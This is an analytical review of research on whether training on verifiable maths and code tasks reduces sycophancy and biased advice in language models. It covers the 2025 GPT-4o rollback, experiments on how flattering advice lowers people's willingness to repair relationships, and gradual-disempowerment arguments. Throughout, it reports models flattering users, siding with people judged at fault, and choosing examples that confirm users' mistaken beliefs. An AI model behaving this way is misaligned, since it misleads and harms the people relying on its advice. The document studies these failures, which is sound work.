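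SFT changed the models' answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model that often declined to take sides. Most of that change came within the first tenth of training. The same base model became 15 points more likely to support immigration after training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

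Preference training usually changed models' values less. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tended to express nearly the same values, so the data gave little signal about which values to favor. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took different sides, preference training could change a model's stance considerably. The standard data still had a visible effect in some cases. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 percentage points, and the third raised it by 1.

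The explanation from Bhatia and colleagues suggests that RLVR should exert no systematic pressure on a model's stance on immigration when it rewards correct solutions to integrals, because right and wrong solutions do not differ in that stance. This is an inference from their results and from the condition on reward, since they studied SFT and preference training rather than RLVR.

The disputes told twice are a more direct test of moral judgment, because Yang's team ran them before and after the training stage that includes RLVR. OLMo 3 cleared both parties in 87.6% of disputes before that stage and 87.5% after it, while Tülu 3 did so in 99.4% and 99.7%. On the separate set of posts whose authors readers had judged at fault, OLMo 3 cleared the author 90.6% of the time before the stage and 90.2% after it, and Tülu 3 went from 99.1% to 99.4%. Both models had a lot of room to improve, since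 a more careful reasoner would presumably notice that clearing both parties is seldom right, but their rates barely changed.

Tülu's figures are so extreme that they may not show partiality to the storyteller. A model that always gives the same verdict would also clear both parties every time, whoever told the story, and the base models behaved almost like that. To distinguish partiality from a fixed answer, researchers could have a neutral onlooker tell the story and see whether the model still clears everyone. The models also had to reply with a verdict alone, so the test doesn't measure how well they would have judged after thinking the dispute through. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark that evaluates how a model reasons about a moral problem more than which verdict it reaches, and it allows for several moral outlooks.

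### Training against flattery directly

Developers can try to reduce a model's flattery directly instead of relying on training in mathematics to do it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, as Hong and colleagues recount. By then, researchers had tried several remedies, including SFT on synthetic data and a penalty for sycophancy in the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should also change the data for pre-training and SFT, because much of the sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

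RLVR could be a remedy if developers built user pressure into checked tasks. A simulated user could object after the model answers a problem, and the checker would grade the model's next answer. If the user objected to every answer and the model was right 80% of the time, the model would get more reward by ignoring the objections. If the user objected only to mistakes, the model would get the most reward by always giving way. Mixing sound and unsound objections, to both right and wrong answers, would reward the model for judging each objection on its merits, though that skill might not transfer to advice.

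Direct training also makes released models harder to interpret. If a new model flatters less than its predecessor, the improvement might come from reasoning, new SFT data or a penalty on agreement, and the finished model's score can't show which. A low rate of changed answers may not mean that the model gives the user's opinion less weight, because it may instead hold its own answers more firmly. To attribute the improvement to RLVR, an outsider needs the checkpoints from before and after that stage, which few developers publish.

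## What uneven correction does as reliance on models grows

A model that has stopped making mistakes in arithmetic but flatters users as much as before is better than the one it replaced. But as people rely on such models for more of their decisions, biased advice could do more harm in total, even as models become more accurate overall. This will happen if five premises are true: errors on checked tasks are falling, some biases in advice and judgment persist, people who see a model succeed at mathematics or code come to trust its advice too, many people receive the same bias, and nothing else removes the bias in time.

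There is strong evidence that errors in mathematics and code have fallen, apart from errors that a faulty checker accepts. There is also good evidence that sycophancy largely remains after the last stage of training in the few open models that researchers have tested stage by stage. The remaining premises are about people, companies and markets, so training experiments can't settle them.

### An illustrative case

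Suppose a user asks a model 90 questions that a program could check and 10 that call for advice. The model gets 20% of the checkable questions wrong and gives biased answers to 30% of the others, so it makes 18 + 3 = 21 errors in 100 answers. Later the user asks five times as many questions of both kinds. The model now gets 2% of the checkable questions wrong, but its advice is as biased as before, so it makes 9 + 15 = 24 errors in 500 answers.

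| | Checked errors | Biased advice | Overall error rate | Biased advice as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: 90 checked, 10 advice | 18 | 3 | 21% | 14% |
| Later, if use had not grown | 1.8 | 3 | 4.8% | 63% |
| Later: 450 checked, 50 advice | 9 | 15 | 4.8% | 63% |
| Later, if the bias had fallen to 6% | 9 | 3 | 2.4% | 25% |

Biased advice grows from 14% to 63% of all errors only because the other errors have disappeared, which is not harmful in itself. The user also gets 15 biased answers instead of 3, but only because they ask for more advice. However, the overall error rate has become a poor guide to how reliable the advice is. A user who knew that the model was right 95% of the time might expect the same of its advice, which is sound only 70% of the time.

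The last row shows exactly what "in time" means. The number of biased answers stays at 3 only if the rate of bias falls as fast as requests for advice grow. If requests double every year, the rate has to halve every year.

Whether the extra 12 biased answers leave the user worse off depends on where he would otherwise have taken the 40 additional questions. The model would be better than a friend who flattered him 40% of the time (16 biased answers) but worse than one who flattered him 10% of the time (4 biased answers).

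### Whether success at one task earns trust at another

People seem to expect an AI system's abilities in different areas to be closely related. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many of those questions another person or an AI system had answered correctly. The researchers had chosen people and AI systems with similar accuracy on each topic. The two-thirds of participants who saw the true scores as they went along still expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely related than a person's.

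Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people's expectations of an assistant carry over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% of the time about travel plans and 90% of the time about pictures. They did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every trial. When a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, the estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates were the main influence on whether participants let the assistant answer for them.

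If the same relation held between mathematics and advice, a user whose estimate for mathematics rose from 80% to 98% would expect the advice to be a modest 5 to 7 points more reliable. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since a system that does well at one task is often more likely to do well at another, though Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational standard. But an inflated estimate may last. Their participants could correct theirs by watching the assistant fail, and even then they revised only about half as fast as they should have under probability theory. Someone who asks for advice about a restaurant gets no such feedback.

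A better model can also lead people into more errors because they use it for more tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) compares a model that can do only arithmetic with a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might give the weaker model only arithmetic and get no wrong answers, but trust the stronger model with all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

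To study how people generalise from a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments. In each, a person saw how a model had answered one question and said whether this changed their expectations about another. The researchers trained a program to predict these judgments and compared its predictions with the actual performance of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's predicted expectations best when wrong answers and missed opportunities mattered equally, but worst for a cautious user who would rely on a model only when 99% sure of it. This reversal is suggestive but weak, because the eight scores for the cautious user all lay between 0.379 and 0.392. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their expectations at all, which is evidence against a general transfer of trust.

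All the questions in these three experiments had right answers, so none of them shows that success at mathematics makes people trust advice. Some evidence suggests that people treat advice differently. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2019, including two field studies with more than 56,000 participants, in which consumers gave less weight to algorithms' advice on tasks they saw as subjective, even though the algorithms often did better than people. Those experiments took place before chatbots were common. People may also act on advice from a system they don't fully trust, as they did in earlier work cited by *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers.

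### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how flattering advice affects people in personal disputes. In two of them, participants imagined having posted a dispute on the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also draws on. Readers had judged the real writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writers' side. Each participant read either a reply that approved of the writer's behaviour or one that agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to either approve or disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

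Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the difference in average rating between participants who received approval and those who received disapproval:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
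| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

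In the second experiment, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less, and thought it was worse, than those who believed that a person had. But the reply's influence on the two groups did not differ significantly. If this is generally true, biased advice can do harm even if a model's success at mathematics doesn't make people trust its advice more. Trust might still make matters worse, because approval had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. A long record of correct answers could make a model seem objective, although Cheng's team did not test this.

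The effects may be smaller outside the laboratory, because the researchers compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the disapproving model to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference could come from an unusually harsh adviser rather than the flattering one. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to think they had little to apologise for. The live experiment shows that a model's verdict can influence people's judgment of their own behaviour, but not how often it makes that judgment worse. All three experiments measured intentions shortly after one exchange, not whether people repaired their relationships.

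### How a model's examples can mislead

A model can strengthen a mistaken belief through the examples it chooses, even if it praises no one and says nothing false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to discover the rule behind them. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or just "even numbers". Suppose also that a tenth of the sequences allowed by the broader rule go up by two.

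If she tells a chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, it may offer 8-10-12 in support. A random example is ten times as likely to go up by two under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so if she assumes this one is random, her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess, so they are no evidence for it. If the broad rule is correct, nine out of ten examples drawn from it at random would have refuted her guess.

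Batista and Griffiths prove that the probability such users assign to each rule does not change when averaged over many users. Individual users grow more certain of their first guess, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as users mistakenly assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

The researchers tested this on 557 people, using GPT-5.1. Every participant started with the sequence 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence.

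| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed chatbot had almost the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, and its users found the rule only a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. It is less clear which feature of the examples matters, because the difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not how to choose sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the uninstructed chatbot, which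 suggests that praise was not the main problem.

This was a short game with little at stake, and people may respond differently when discussing beliefs they care about. But the same thing could easily happen with advice. A user who asks whether people like him succeed in the restaurant business might get five accurate stories about people who left salaried jobs and prospered, but he couldn't tell from them how many similar restaurants closed.

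### Whether many people receive the same bias

Cheng's team also found that 11 models from seven developers approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since released many newer models. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and a user's friends might well be more indulgent than either. Still, the results make it unlikely that flattery was peculiar to one company's models.

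A single product can also reach a very large number of people. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and acknowledged that one default personality could not suit them all. A second opinion also becomes less useful if models share a bias. Suppose two advisers each flatter a user 30% of the time. If they do so independently, both will flatter him 9% of the time, but if they always flatter on the same questions, both will do so 30% of the time. The average rates for the 11 models don't show how often they err on the same questions.

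Even if every model flatters its users, the flattery pushes them in different directions. When two flatmates separately describe their quarrel to a flattering model, each gets an answer that blames the other. Their views move further apart, and the quarrel becomes harder to settle. A model biased towards recommending care homes would instead push thousands of families towards the same decision, and could change how a whole country looks after its old people. There is much less evidence that models share this kind of bias. Bhatia and colleagues found that the examples used in SFT could shift a model's stance on immigration in quite different ways, so models from different developers may not have the same bias on such questions.

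### Whether other forces remove the bias in time

The strongest objection to the argument is that RLVR is only one part of how developers improve models. They can also train directly against flattery, use judge models to penalise it and respond to complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of users complaining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

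The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The case shows how easily a developer can make a bias worse while trying to improve a model, although on this account the cause was not training on mathematics or code.

OpenAI's pre-release checks also failed to catch the sycophancy. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back future models over behaviour problems.

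Other forces can clearly remove a bias like this one in time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, while training on mathematics might never have corrected the bias. But this bias was conspicuous because it appeared suddenly, affected a great many conversations and was much stronger than anything users had seen the week before. A slight bias that has been present for years is harder to notice because users see no sudden change.

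The rollback probably left a milder bias in place. The GPT-4o answers that sided with the writers in the imagined disputes came from a version released in November 2024, months before the failed update, and OpenAI did not have to withdraw that version within days.

Users are unlikely to notice a small change in how often a model flatters them. If an update raised the share of flattering answers from 30% to 90%, a researcher who graded about ten answers from each version would probably detect the difference. If it raised the share from 30% to 35%, the researcher would need about 1,400 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. No individual user collects that many. A developer easily could, but only if it had already thought to look for that bias and could recognise examples of it.

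Market pressure may also work against correction. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and those who had received approval were at least 13% more likely to say they would use the adviser again. A company that relied on ratings and repeat visits would see a mildly flattering model as an improvement, just as OpenAI's early users seemed to like the update. Companies have reasons to resist this pressure, though these are weakest when users enjoy a bias and nobody measures it. Public embarrassment hurt OpenAI, and its customers may value candour once they learn they have not been getting it.

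The premise is therefore most plausible for biases that are slight, pleasant and hard to define, and much less plausible for flattery in general, which researchers can now measure and developers have promised to test for. A measured bias could still do more harm over time if developers reduced it more slowly than requests for advice grew.

### The link to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. On this view, ordinary trends and incentives could gradually erode people's influence over society's main systems, which could end in an existential catastrophe even if no single advance in AI was transformative.

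Uneven correction could contribute to such a process. As models became more capable, people might reasonably ask them for more help, and a bias that nobody had measured could affect a growing share of decisions about work, family and politics. Developers would have little commercial reason to correct the bias, because users like being told they are right. All this could happen without anyone intending it, and no single step would look dangerous.

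But the argument of Kulveit and colleagues goes well beyond the evidence on advice. The experiments show that one exchange can change what people say about a dispute or a number puzzle shortly afterwards, but not that the effects build up over years, that people fail to learn from bad outcomes, or that institutions stop responding to what people want. Correcting the advice would also not remove the risk, because the argument doesn't depend on bias. People might hand over even more of their decisions to an accurate and candid adviser, since they would have better reasons to trust it, and could lose influence that way.

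*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside people's gradual loss of influence. In the GPT-4o case, users' complaints interrupted the process. Kulveit and colleagues need a reason to think that such interruptions will become rarer or less effective as people rely on models more. A bias too slight for users to notice would be one, but there is no direct evidence yet that such a bias has changed how an institution works.
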